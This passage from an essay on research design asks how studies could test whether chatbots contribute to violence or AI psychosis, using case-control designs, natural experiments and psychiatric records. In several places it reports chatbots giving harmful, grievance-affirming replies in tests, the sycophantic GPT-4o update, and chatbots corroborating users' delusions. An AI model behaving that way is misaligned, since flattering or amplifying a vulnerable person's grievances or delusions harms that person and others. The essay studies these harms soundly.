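1. The reply. The chatbot has to write something harmful to Martin. Simulated conversations show that many models do this with some users, but researchers deliberately write difficult prompts, so a failure rate of 40% in a test doesn't mean that 40% of angry users receive such replies.
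2. The belief. Martin has to believe the reply, and hate the official more than he would have done otherwise. The trials show that a short conversation can change the average participant's views. One has to assume that this also applies to lonely, resentful or deluded people, and that the effect lasts or builds up over months.
3. The intention. His hatred has to become a decision to attack. The trials described here did not measure this. The closest result is the reduced willingness to repair a quarrel, and there is a very long way from refusing to apologize to deciding to stab someone.
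4. The act. He has to obtain a weapon, reach the official and not lose his nerve. Chail got as far as the castle grounds and then surrendered.

A real effect at one step can shrink or disappear at the next. Suppose 40% of men like Martin would come to see the official as an enemy who deserves to suffer, and a chatbot's agreement raises this to 50%. Suppose 1 in 100 men with this belief decide to attack, and 1 in 10 of those go through with it. Attacks would then rise from 400 to 500 per million men.

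That result assumes that a belief a man forms with a chatbot's help is as likely to lead to violence as one he forms without it. If it is only half as likely, because he holds it less deeply, attacks would rise to 450. If talking to the chatbot also relieved some of the men's anger, so that only 1 in 125 believers decided to attack, the total would stay at 400. A trial that measured belief would show the same harmful effect in all three cases.

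The opposite error is also possible. A chatbot might leave Martin's opinion of the official unchanged but persuade him that he is the sort of man who acts, and a trial that measured only his opinions would miss that effect.

### Substitute endpoints

In medical research, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome researchers care about. They use blood pressure, for example, because waiting for strokes takes years. A surrogate works only if changing it reliably changes the outcome. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs known to suppress irregular heartbeats, which predicted death. Patients who took the drugs died at a higher rate than those who took a placebo.

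Nobody has shown that when an intervention changes people's attitudes by a certain amount, the number of attacks also changes. The weak link between radical opinion and violent action is a good reason to doubt that it does.

Average attitudes are an especially poor substitute because attackers are far from average. Suppose hostility follows a bell curve and only people more than 4.5 standard deviations above the mean commit attacks. That would be about 3.4 people per million. If chatbots made everyone more hostile by a tenth of a standard deviation, researchers running a trial would call the effect small, but the number of attackers would rise by more than half, to 5.4 per million.

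If chatbots made the average person calmer by the same amount but also increased the differences between people, widening the spread of the curve by 10%, a trial would show that chatbots reduce average hostility. But the number of attackers would quadruple, to about 14 per million. Both calculations are too crude because they treat attackers as the most hostile people, but a more realistic model would make the average even less informative.

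Researchers can measure changes in the spread of scores as well as in the average, and they can report results separately for vulnerable people, but it is hard to find enough of them. If 1% of the public is highly vulnerable, a trial with 2,000 participants would include about 20 highly vulnerable people, or ten in each group. Even if a chatbot raised the scores of the ten in the chatbot group by 30 points on a 100-point hostility scale and affected nobody else, that group's average would rise by only 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance in a trial of that size.

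Researchers could recruit vulnerable people, perhaps through clinics, and compare an ordinary chatbot with one that challenges delusions and encourages contact with friends. Such a trial would be easier to justify because its purpose would be to help. But the researchers would have to step in when a participant began to deteriorate, so they would still measure worsening symptoms or hostile statements rather than violence.

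## Which comparison groups would make the evidence informative?

Researchers can study actual attacks, without assigning anyone to use a chatbot, by comparing people who already use chatbots in different ways. The most direct method is a cohort study, in which researchers record how each person uses chatbots, follow everyone over time and count the attacks each group commits.

Attacks are too rare for this to be practical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk, a study with two equal groups needs about 65 attacks in total:

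attacks needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 2)² ≈ 65

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection, and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of the doubled risk. If unexposed people commit one attack per million a year and exposed people commit two, the average is 1.5. At that rate, researchers would need about 44 million person-years to observe 65 attacks, or 44 million people followed for one year or 4.4 million for ten.

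The study would have to be even larger if the groups were unequal in size. If only 7% of people used chatbots in the way that causes concern, which is about the share of young American adults who use them for companionship, the study would need about 250 attacks and 235 million person-years. Researchers could not question that many people about their conversations.

### Working backwards from the attack

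Medical researchers face the same difficulty with rare diseases. The BMJ's *Case-control studies* describes one solution, which is to start with people who already have the disease and compare their past exposure with that of people who don't. A case-control study of attacks has four steps.

1. Define the cases before looking at anyone's chatbot use. A definition might be "everyone aged 16 to 40 who attacked strangers, officials or a school alone in Canada between 2025 and 2028". Researchers then have to include every such attacker they can find, including those who never touched a chatbot.
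2. Choose controls from the population that produced the cases. A useful check is whether the person would have entered the study as a case if he had committed an attack. A 25-year-old in Toronto passes, but a 25-year-old in Texas does not.
3. Measure exposure in the same way for both groups and over the same dates. If researchers read the attackers' logs but only ask the controls to estimate their use, any difference may come from the method.
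4. Divide the attackers' odds of exposure by the controls' odds to get the odds ratio.

Suppose 20% of controls had the exposure and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. With one control per attacker, they would need about 172 attackers. With four, they would need about 102 attackers and 410 controls, and with ten, about 88 attackers. Adding controls therefore helps a good deal at first and then very little, because the small number of attackers still limits the study's power.

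A case-control study requires far less observation than 44 million person-years, but the method is easy to misuse. Schulz and Grimes (2002), in *Case-control studies*, quote Rothman's complaint that because such studies can be cheap and quick, many people have attempted them without understanding the basic principles of epidemiology. Carelessly chosen controls can create a false association or hide a real one.

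Even 102 attackers are hard to find. *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence* (Clemmow, Gill and colleagues, 2020) combined American lone-actor terrorists with people who had killed at least four victims alone, for a total of 183 offenders from 1990 to 2016, or about seven a year. At that rate, collecting 102 cases in the United States would take 15 years. A faster study would have to cover several countries or include attacks with fewer deaths.

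### Four possible comparison groups

The choice of controls also decides which question the study answers.

| Controls | Question the comparison answers | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The general public | Are people with this kind of chatbot use more likely to attack? | Attackers had more troubles to begin with |
| Other violent offenders | Is this use linked to one kind of violence more than another? | An effect on both kinds cancels out |
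| Radicals who stayed out of attacks | Among people who accept violence, is this use linked to taking part? | An effect on becoming radical disappears |
| People referred to the authorities who did not attack | Among people who cause concern, does this use distinguish attackers? | The authorities may have prevented attacks, and chatbot records may have prompted referrals |

Members of the public are the right controls for the broadest question, but confounding is likely to be worst in this group. The Base Rate Study, by Clemmow and colleagues, surveyed members of the public.

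Other violent offenders resemble attackers more closely. Clemmow and colleagues compared terrorists with mass murderers and sorted them by background into "stable", "criminal" and "unstable" groups. Nearly half of the terrorists were in the stable group, compared with 19.1% of the mass murderers, while about a third of each were in the criminal group. No group contained only one type of offender. This similarity makes the comparison fairer in some ways, but if heavy chatbot use doubled the risk of both kinds of killing, terrorists and mass murderers would have the same excess of heavy users, and the odds ratio between them would be 1.

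Comparing attackers only with other radicals can hide an effect at an earlier stage. If chatbots tripled the chance of becoming radical but had no influence on which radicals attacked, the comparison would show no difference in chatbot use. Researchers could detect the earlier effect by adding a second control group from the general public. If 20% of the public, 40% of non-attacking radicals and 40% of attackers were heavy chatbot users, heavy use would be associated with holding radical opinions but not with which radicals attacked.

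People referred to the authorities are a possible comparison group because police or health workers already hold files on them. *Beyond binary* (Seaward, Marchment and colleagues, 2024) analysed 404 referrals to a British hub that helps people already in counter-extremism programmes who may have mental health needs. The study found more differences when it separated four kinds of behaviour, such as vulnerability to radicalization and planning violence, than when it divided people into violent and nonviolent. But the "violent" group consisted largely of people who had planned, intended or threatened violence, since the hub did not deal with convicted terrorists. Seaward and colleagues also warn that treatment or supervision may have kept people known to the authorities from attacking.

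Using people referred to the police as controls creates a further problem in chatbot cases, because companies now refer users on the basis of their conversations. Suppose chatbot use has no effect on violence, and 20% of attackers are heavy users. If company referrals raise the share of heavy users among the controls to 35%, the odds ratio will be about 0.46. Heavy use would appear to roughly halve the risk of an attack, only because it helped bring the controls to the attention of the police.

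### Extremists who attacked and extremists who did not

The closest existing model for such a study is *Understanding (non)involvement in terrorist violence* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023), which did not involve chatbots. It compared 103 extremists who had planned, prepared or carried out a terrorist attack with 103 who had not. Both groups accepted terrorist violence in principle. They came from Europe, North America and, in one case, Australia, and were active at some point between 1980 and 2020. Half of the 206 were right-wing extremists and half were jihadists.

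Many of the controls had committed hate crimes or vandalism, and others had spread propaganda or raised money. Schuurman and Carthy chose controls who had left extremism, because an active extremist may attack later and one in prison may have been arrested just before he could.

They coded each person on up to 159 items, recording where possible whether each item was present before radicalization, during it or both. Their average kappa was 0.65, so they disagreed on a fair number of items. The table gives some of the differences they found for the period during radicalization. People with missing information are left out, so the totals vary.

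| During radicalization | Involved in terrorist violence | Not involved | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had access to firearms or explosives | 83 of 103 | 38 of 99 | 6.7 |
| Stated an intention to commit deadly violence | 67 of 98 | 28 of 98 | 5.4 |
| Became more isolated | 28 of 102 | 10 of 102 | 3.5 |
| Was in a relationship | 46 of 102 | 65 of 103 | 0.48 |
| Was raising children | 15 of 103 | 35 of 102 | 0.33 |
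| Belonged to an extremist group | 58 of 103 | 86 of 103 | 0.25 |
| Kept or increased contact with people of other views | 12 of 96 | 48 of 101 | 0.16 |

Members of extremist groups were less likely to be involved in attacks, which surprised Schuurman and Carthy. They suggest that many groups restrain their members because terrorism would bring arrests and destroy the group. But when they analysed several factors together, the odds of involvement were about 14 times as high for people aligned with a group or movement that regarded violence as the only effective method. The association is clear, but its size is uncertain (95% interval 4.7 to 42).

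The last row of the table is relevant to the claim that a chatbot does harm by replacing people who would object. Extremists who attacked were much less likely to have kept in touch with people who disagreed with them. This is consistent with the idea that contact with people who disagree restrains violence, but someone who has decided to attack may also avoid friends who would argue with him or notice what he was doing.

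Access to weapons raises a similar difficulty. Schuurman and Carthy counted obtaining weapons as a way of preparing an attack, so for some people it was part of the outcome rather than something that led to it. Asking a chatbot about weapons is likewise part of preparation.

### What the timing adds

In a second paper on the same 206 people, *Contextualizing involvement in terrorist violence by considering non-significant findings* (2023), Schuurman and Carthy compared factors before and during radicalization. Being in a relationship beforehand made no difference (odds ratio 1.01), but being in one during radicalization was associated with not taking part in attacks. Similarly, attackers and non-attackers had been about equally isolated beforehand, but the attackers became more isolated later. A chatbot study that recorded only whether attackers were lonely at the end would miss this change.

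Some of the other changes over time are less convincing. Schuurman and Carthy report that having a job or being in school was linked to staying out of attacks during radicalization but not before it. Yet the odds ratios were almost the same, at 0.41 and 0.46. The result for the period before radicalization missed statistical significance because few people in either group had been without work or school then, which made the estimate less precise. This is weak evidence that work began to matter only after people had radicalized.

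The study has other weaknesses that a chatbot study would have to avoid. Schuurman and Carthy had interviews for 32 of the controls but for only five of those involved in violence, and one of those five interviews was with a lone actor's child. They relied entirely on secondary sources, such as news reports and court verdicts, for 85 of those involved in violence and 32 of the controls. They also tested 118 associations. About six would have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance, although 39 passed it and the strongest passed a much stricter test.

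Choosing former extremists as controls also has a drawback. People may leave extremism because they have children, in which case parents would be common among the controls even if parenthood did nothing to prevent attacks. The problem would be worse in a chatbot study. A man who left extremism in 2015 could not have discussed his beliefs with ChatGPT before leaving, so comparing him with someone who attacked in 2026 would create a false association between chatbot use and violence. The controls would need to have been radical at the same time as the attackers.

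The number of lone actors is also small. In *Who Commits Terrorism Alone?* (2023), Schuurman and Carthy divide the 103 people involved in violence into 45 lone actors and 58 who belonged to groups. With 45 lone actors, four controls for each and 20% of controls exposed, a study could reliably detect an odds ratio of about 2.75 or more, but would probably miss a doubled risk.

### Sampling a company's own users

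A chatbot company could avoid some of these problems because it has dated records of everyone who uses its product. Whenever a user commits an attack, researchers could compare the attacker's log with the logs of four randomly chosen users of similar age in the same country who had not attacked by that date. They would read all five logs only up to that date. A user chosen as a control in June would become a case if he attacked in November.

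Epidemiologists call this density sampling. *Classification of study designs* (Pearce, 2012) illustrates it with an invented population of 20,000 people, half of them exposed to something that doubles the rate of a disease. Counting the cases and person-years for everybody gives a rate ratio of 2.00. Comparing the 2,765 people who fall ill with the same number of controls, sampled over time in this way, also gives 2.00. Drawing the controls only from people still healthy at the end gives 2.11.

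Attacks are far rarer than Pearce's hypothetical disease, so those figures would be almost identical for attacks. The main advantage of choosing controls by date is that attackers and controls will have used the same versions of the chatbot.

Teaching slides on CTSpedia, a website for medical researchers, recommend sampling within a cohort when a measurement is expensive, such as a test on stored blood. The same reasoning applies to chatbot conversations, which take a long time to read. Chail exchanged more than 5,000 messages with his chatbot in about three weeks. No team could read hundreds of millions of such logs, but a team could read samples from about 500 of them.

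Researchers would have to draw controls from a pool that includes closed accounts, and the company would have to keep those accounts' records long enough. Companies close some accounts because of violent messages, as OpenAI did with Van Rootselaar's eight months before the shooting. If the controls came only from accounts that were open on the day of an attack, none of them would have been banned, and a ban would wrongly seem to distinguish attackers from other users. Researchers also should not match attackers and controls on the number of messages they sent, because that would make the groups equal in the thing being studied.

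Researchers can use one company's logs to compare how attackers and other customers used its product, but not to find out whether its users commit attacks more often than people who use no chatbot. The logs also leave out use of other companies' chatbots, so an attacker who spent his evenings on Replika could appear in ChatGPT's records as someone who occasionally asked for recipes.

### Comparing attackers with their earlier selves

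The case-crossover design compares what someone was doing just before an event with what the same person was doing at an earlier time, so it needs no other people. *A formal causal interpretation of the case-crossover design* (Shahn, Hernán and Robins, 2022) explains it with a study of exercise and heart attacks. In a simplified version, researchers ask each patient whether he exercised in the hour before his heart attack and whether he did in the same hour the day before.

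Patients who exercised at both times or neither don't affect the result. Researchers count the patients who exercised just before the heart attack but not the day before, and divide by the number who did the reverse. The original study estimated a ratio of 5.9, with a 95% interval of 4.6 to 7.7. Because the method compares each patient's behavior at two times, lasting differences between people, such as sex, upbringing or a long-standing illness, cannot explain the result as they could in an ordinary comparison.

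This design would be useful for studying attackers, whose backgrounds are hard to match, but planned attacks usually wouldn't meet the conditions that Shahn and colleagues list for it. The outcome has to begin suddenly, and the exposure's effect has to be brief. Exposure must not be rising or falling over time for other reasons, and nothing that changes during the period may affect both the exposure and the outcome. They also show that the estimated size of an effect can be wrong if the effect varies between people, and they recommend the design more for testing whether there is an effect than for measuring it.

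Planning breaks the last two conditions about exposure. Someone preparing an attack may ask a chatbot about targets and weapons, and may talk to it more because he is frightened or has stopped seeing his friends. Suppose chatbots have no influence on 100 attackers. In an ordinary week, each has a 20% chance of using one heavily, but during the last week of planning the chance is 40%. If use in the two weeks is otherwise unrelated, the numbers would be:

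- heavy use only in the last week: 100 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 attackers
- heavy use only in the earlier week: 100 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 attackers

Dividing 32 by 12 gives about 2.7, so the chatbot would appear to nearly triple the risk of an attack, when in fact the coming attack had doubled the chance of heavy chatbot use.

Comparing the same person at different times can also mislead when people start using something and never stop. *Bias Due to Within-Subject Exposure Dependency*, a simulation study of medicines, notes that such people can only be unexposed first and exposed later, so they can only count as evidence that the exposure caused the outcome. For example, if researchers compared the week before Chail entered the castle grounds with a week in mid-November, he would count as evidence that Replika led to the attempt because he joined on 2 December, even though he had already bought the crossbow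 by mid-November.

Drug researchers can partly correct for a similar bias, in which the early symptoms of an illness lead a patient to take a medicine that then seems to cause the illness. *Association between venlafaxine use and the risk of withdrawal from nonopioid substances*, a study of an antidepressant, excluded the seven days before each event and compared each patient with a "future case" of the same age and sex, who had the same kind of event 60 to 180 days later. Future cases share the general trend in the medicine's use, and often some of the early symptoms.

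Future attackers would likewise be better controls than ordinary people, but they would usually be at an earlier stage of planning, so some of the bias would remain. Ignoring the last seven days before an attack would not help much either, since the boy in Pirkkala reportedly spent four to six months preparing. Ignoring the last six months would remove most of the planning, but also the period when a chatbot was most likely to affect whether someone persisted.

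The design is better suited to unplanned violence. Researchers could ask whether men who assaulted a partner in a sudden rage were more likely to have discussed that partner with a chatbot in the hour before the assault than in the same hour a week earlier. Even then, a quarrel that day might have caused both the conversation and the assault.

### A study that researchers could carry out

The best feasible design is probably a case-control study in several countries, with about 102 attackers as cases and 410 members of the public as controls. Researchers would use police and court records to identify every lone attacker who met the definition, whether or not anyone had mentioned a chatbot. The main analysis should count only completed attacks. Police discover some plots because of chatbot conversations, so including foiled plots would overrepresent chatbot users among the cases.

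The exposure should be narrower than "used a chatbot". One suitable measure is the average hours a week a person spent in personal or emotional conversation with any chatbot over a year. For the attacker and the four matched controls, that year would end at the first dated sign that the attacker was considering violence, such as a message, a search or a purchase. This excludes most chatbot use during the planning, so Chail would count as unexposed.

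A person may start thinking about violence before the earliest surviving sign of it, so researchers should repeat the analysis with the end date set three and six months earlier. If the association disappears, the original result probably reflected early planning. Many studies lack basic information about timing. Of the 73 terrorist samples in *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, only ten showed whether mental health difficulties came before the terrorism or its detection.

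This design tests whether chatbot use helps lead people towards violence. It cannot show whether a chatbot keeps someone going after he has decided to attack, which was the more plausible effect in Chail's case. To test that, researchers would need a separate comparison with people who expressed a similar intention at about the same time but did not act on it.

Coders should not know whose log they are reading. A technician would remove names and places, cut every log at its end date and mix the attackers' logs with the controls'. Two coders would then rate a random sample of exchanges from each log for features decided in advance, such as agreement with a grievance or encouragement to see friends. Afterwards they would guess which people had attacked. Four in five logs belong to controls, so a coder who always guessed "control" would be right 80% of the time. The guesses should therefore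 be checked for whether coders identified attackers more often than expected by chance. If they did, the logs probably still contained clues to who had attacked.

Researchers would also need information about people's troubles before they began using chatbots. Health records can provide dated diagnoses for both groups. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, used patients' electronic records to estimate how common AI psychosis was at a large medical centre. Such records are much less useful for measuring chatbot use, since many doctors may never have asked about it.

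Getting the controls' conversations is the hardest part. Researchers could ask people to donate them, as in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the study of 19 users' logs discussed earlier. Those logs came from the Human Line Project and from an ethics-approved survey of people who said chatbot use had harmed them. Using volunteers as a comparison group creates a bias. Suppose 20% of attackers and 20% of the public are heavy chatbot users, but only half of the heavy users in the public agree to share their logs, compared with 90% of everyone else. Heavy users would then make up only 12% of the controls, and the odds ratio would be 1.8 even though the true value is 1.

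A random sample taken without asking each person would avoid this, but would require reading the private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. It could be justified only with legal authority and strict limits. An independent body could link police, health and company records inside a secure facility, replace names with codes and release only grouped results. Coders would see short extracts that they could not copy or search. The organizers would also have to decide beforehand what to do if a coder finds a control who seems to be planning an attack, and which other findings to withhold from the police. A low threshold for reporting would make the study a form of mass surveillance.

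If the study found an odds ratio of exactly 2, the 95% interval would run from about 1.2 to 3.2. The odds ratio alone would not give the number of attacks that chatbots caused. If 20% of people were exposed and the whole association were causal, then without the exposure about one attack in six would not have happened when it did. In a country with 12 such attacks a year, that would be two attacks, and the study could not identify which two.

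## Can changes to chatbots and routine reporting reveal their effects?

Even a well-run case-control study compares people who chose how to use a chatbot, and troubled people may choose differently from others. Sometimes, however, a company or government alters, withdraws or blocks a chatbot for many people on the same day. Researchers call this a natural experiment, meaning that people's exposure changes for reasons unrelated to them. Suppose threats then rise among the affected users but not among similar users who were unaffected. Because the affected users' earlier troubles did not all begin on the day of the change, those troubles are unlikely to explain the rise.

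### Seven changes with known dates

| Change | Who it affected | What researchers could measure | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update, 25 April 2025; OpenAI began reversing it on 28 April | Most ChatGPT users | Daily rate of threats and manic messages | Memory across chats had just arrived |
| Memory across chats, from 10 April 2025 | At first, paying users outside Europe | Threats, signs of delusion, hours of use | Florida State University shooting on 17 April |
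| Retirement of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 13 February 2026 | The few users who still chose it | Crisis contacts, psychiatric admissions | Tumbler Ridge shooting three days earlier |
| End of open-ended chat for under-18s on Character.AI, by 25 November 2025 | Teenagers the app knew to be under 18 | Emergency visits at age 17 and at age 18 | Teenagers could move to other apps |
| ChatGPT for Teens, from 18 August 2026 | Users aged 13 to 17 | Night-time use, emergency visits | Start of the school year |
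| Italy's block on ChatGPT, from 31 March to 28 April 2023 | People in Italy | Crisis calls in Italy and in nearby countries | Easter holidays |
| ChatGPT outage of more than ten hours, 10 June 2025 | Users in many countries | Crisis calls, hour by hour | Users could switch to other chatbots |

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o looks like the best candidate for a natural experiment because OpenAI admitted that the update made the model too sycophantic. But it lasted only about four days and reached almost everyone at once, which leaves no obvious comparison group. OpenAI then restored an earlier GPT-4o that also agreed readily with its users, so the comparison is only between more and less sycophancy. Four days may also be too short to show an effect, since *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety, describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions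 over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. Morrin and colleagues point out that OpenAI introduced memory across chats in the same month, so the cluster of harms reported in mid-2025 could reflect either change or growing use.

The retirement of GPT-4o affected far fewer people. OpenAI said 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but some of them were deeply attached to it. If crisis calls rose among these users afterwards, the cause might be grief at losing a companion, and that grief would not show whether the companion had been good or bad for them. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4o once, when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and restored it for paying users within days. Researchers could compare those users with free users, who did not get it back, though people who pay for a chatbot probably rely on it more.

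Age limits are more promising because they apply to 17-year-olds but not to 18-year-olds, and the two groups are much alike. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that the global release of ChatGPT for Teens began on 18 August. It reminds teenagers to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours and lets families set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). In late October OpenAI announced that it would also tighten limits on weapons information for teenagers, even when a question seems harmless, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports.

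However, other things also change when people turn 18. In much of the United States, for example, they gain the right to buy a rifle. OpenAI also relies partly on software that predicts a user's age. If the software classifies some 17-year-olds as adults and some 18-year-olds as children, the comparison will understate any effect.

### Outcomes common enough to count

None of these changes could reveal an effect on attacks. The American dataset of lone-actor terrorists and mass murderers described earlier averages about seven offenders a year, or 0.08 every four days. If the sycophantic update had doubled the rate, the expected number over four days would be 0.15. Either way, researchers would most probably observe no attacks.

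Threats, crisis contacts and psychiatric admissions are much more frequent than violence, and each has a date. But they are only indirect measures of violence, and their numbers depend on more than people's state of mind. OpenAI says ChatGPT directs distressed users to local crisis services. A safer version could therefore increase crisis calls. The number of threats OpenAI refers to the police depends on its criteria, which it changed within months of retiring GPT-4o. Admissions depend partly on whether a hospital has a free bed.

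Hospital totals can also hide a large effect on a small group. Suppose 7% of a city's residents use a chatbot for companionship and an update raises their risk of admission by half. Total admissions would rise by only 3.5%. In a city with 100 psychiatric admissions a week, that is three or four more, while chance alone moves the weekly number by up to about 20 in either direction. Researchers therefore need to know which patients used the chatbot.

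### A worked example

Memory lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. A user with a grievance no longer has to explain it again in each conversation, and the chatbot can bring it up without being asked. OpenAI gave this feature to paying users on 10 April 2025 but delayed it in Europe for some weeks. The delay was presumably due to regulation and unrelated to users' mental health, so it makes a reasonable natural experiment.

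A difference-in-differences study compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. The figures in this table are invented. They are the number of users who threatened to harm someone, per 100,000 paying users.

| | 27 March to 9 April | 10 to 23 April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside Europe (memory from 10 April) | 40 | 52 | +12, or 30% |
| Europe (no memory yet) | 30 | 36 | +6, or 20% |

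Threats per 100,000 users rose by 12 outside Europe and by 6 in Europe, where nobody had the memory feature. Subtracting the European increase gives an estimated effect of 6, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would give 12. The subtraction assumes that, without memory, threats would have risen by the same number in both places. If researchers instead assume the same percentage increase, the number outside Europe would have reached 48 without memory, and the estimated effect is only 4. They should choose between these two assumptions before seeing the results.

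Even with large groups, the estimate would be uncertain. With two million users in each group, the 95% interval for the effect would run from a 6% fall to a 25% rise, and with 20 million in each, from a 4% to a 13% rise.

The estimate also depends on several assumptions:

- Without memory, threats would have followed the same trend in both places. Researchers can check whether they did so in earlier months, but this would not protect them from a sudden local event. The Florida State University shooting took place a week after the release, and Americans probably wrote more about shootings afterwards.
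- The groups stay the same. Some people may have subscribed in order to get memory, so researchers should include only those who were already paying on 9 April.
- Europeans did not get the feature early, for instance by using an American account.
- Memory did not alter how easily the researchers could detect a threat. A user whose chatbot remembers his plan may refer to it in a few words that a filter would miss.
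- No other change affected only one group. The sycophantic update reached both, so the subtraction would remove its effect, unless sycophancy does more harm when the chatbot also remembers. Stopping on 23 April avoids this problem but leaves only two weeks for harm to develop.

### Case reports on the model of drug safety

Natural experiments are possible only when someone makes a change, but reports of harm can be collected all the time. Medicines regulators already do this, and Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that regulators such as Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency could log AI-related mental health harms in a similar way.

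A routine reporting system begins with a standard report. For a medicine, the report needs at least an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. A chatbot report would also need the model version, because companies change models without changing the product's name. It should give the dates when heavy use began, symptoms first appeared and the person first made a violent statement, along with any drug use or loss of sleep. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* gives doctors a structure for asking about patients' AI use, their reasons for it, attachment, risk and daily functioning, although it describes the evidence on conversations about violence as limited.

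Analysts then look for signals, which are combinations of product and harm that are reported more often than expected. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about ChatGPT and 1,000 about other chatbots, and 20 in each set mention threats to other people. The proportional reporting ratio is 2% divided by 2%, or 1. Drug regulators commonly look more closely when the ratio is 2 or more and based on at least three cases. Analysts can calculate this ratio without knowing how many people use each product.

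The ratio is, however, very sensitive to publicity. If news of a shooting prompted 30 more people to report threats involving ChatGPT, the ratio would rise to 2.4 without any change in the chatbot. A harm that every chatbot causes equally would produce no signal. The ratio also depends on who reports. In the collection that Morrin and colleagues analysed, Character.AI was the chatbot in 14% of first-hand accounts but only 2% of those from relatives and other observers.

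Doctors come closest to testing whether a drug caused one patient's reaction by recording whether the reaction fades when the patient stops the drug (dechallenge) and whether it returns if the patient takes the drug again (rechallenge). Both are harder to interpret with chatbots. People often stop using a chatbot because they have entered hospital, where they also receive medication and start to sleep. It would be unethical to give someone a chatbot again to see whether their delusions return, though some patients go back to using one on their own.

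*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* is a case report of a patient whose doctors regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the main cause. They suggest agreeing with some patients on plans to restrict chatbot access during acute illness. If clinics introduced such plans in random order, researchers could compare recovery with and without them while all patients received ordinary treatment.

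A form that people fill in once is not enough to show whether they recover. In Morrin and colleagues' collection, 8 accounts reported recovery and 30 reported continuing symptoms, but the outcome was unclear in the rest, about four out of five. A reporting system would have to contact people again after, say, one, three and six months.

### What psychiatric records contain

Hospital records avoid some of the bias of volunteered reports because doctors write them for other purposes. Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group in Denmark searched the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings of those words. Two researchers independently read every note the search found and settled disagreements by discussion.

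Of more than 10.7 million notes, 181 contained one of the terms, covering 126 patients. For 38 patients, the notes were compatible with harm from chatbot use. The main problem was delusions in 11 of them, suicidality or self-harm in 6 and eating disorders in 5, with smaller numbers in other categories. Violence towards others was not one of the named categories. The notes also described seemingly constructive uses by 32 patients, such as talking to a chatbot to relieve loneliness.

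Fortune (2026) reported that the research "shows increased use of chatbots may lead to worsening symptoms", but the researchers did not measure how much anyone used a chatbot and could not know how the 38 patients would have fared without one. Their definition of potential harm also included cases in which the chatbot was only the object of a delusion. Aarhus University's *New research* reports Østergaard's stronger conclusion that the present approach to chatbots is too risky and needs central regulation. That may be a sensible precaution, but it goes beyond what the 38 cases establish about cause.

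The search almost certainly missed many users. Only about one patient in 430 had a note mentioning a chatbot, so if even a tenth of the patients had used one, nearly 98% of those users would have gone unrecorded. Doctors did not ask about chatbots systematically, and they are more likely to write down a problem than a pleasant conversation. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, says that some patients admit using a chatbot but not what they told it. Mentions of chatbots in the Danish notes rose over time, and Østergaard thinks this is partly because staff became more aware of them, according to Healthcare in Europe.

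An American study links its cases more directly to a particular model. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, apparently a version of the work by Bergson and colleagues mentioned earlier, searched Vanderbilt University Medical Center's records from December 2022 to April 2026. Of 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI, raters classed 28 as having AI psychosis. In 18 of those 28, the chatbot seemed to have amplified an existing problem. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded conversation with an AI, so counting every patient whose notes mentioned AI would have greatly exaggerated the number of cases.

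Most of the 28 cases date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and the researchers connect this with the model's sycophancy. But about 57% of the period they searched came after that release, so most cases would fall after it even if the rate had stayed the same. The rate would probably have risen anyway as more people used chatbots and more doctors asked about them.

Two planned projects could add some of the missing information. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes a search of anonymized London records that will also examine which groups of patients use chatbots. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* reports that researchers in California intend to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories. Comparing dated logs with dated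 treatment records could show which symptoms came before the chatbot use.

All of these systems depend on patients, so an attacker who never sees a doctor, or who dies in the attack, will not appear in them unless the police also report cases.

### What the companies know

Chatbot companies hold the most complete data. They know which version each user talked to, when, and what both sides wrote. They also run randomized experiments. Before releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, OpenAI tested it on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, but the test should also have measured harm. If companies counted threats, signs of delusion and all-night sessions in every such test, they could detect some harmful changes before release, without the assumptions that a natural experiment requires.

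OpenAI's process for dealing with violence produces a count at each stage. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff review it and may dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Investigators can then refer it to the police. By late 2026 OpenAI had published only the last of these counts, the total of over 200 police referrals mentioned earlier, and only for one quarter. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not break the total down by country or type of threat, or say how many referrals led to arrests.

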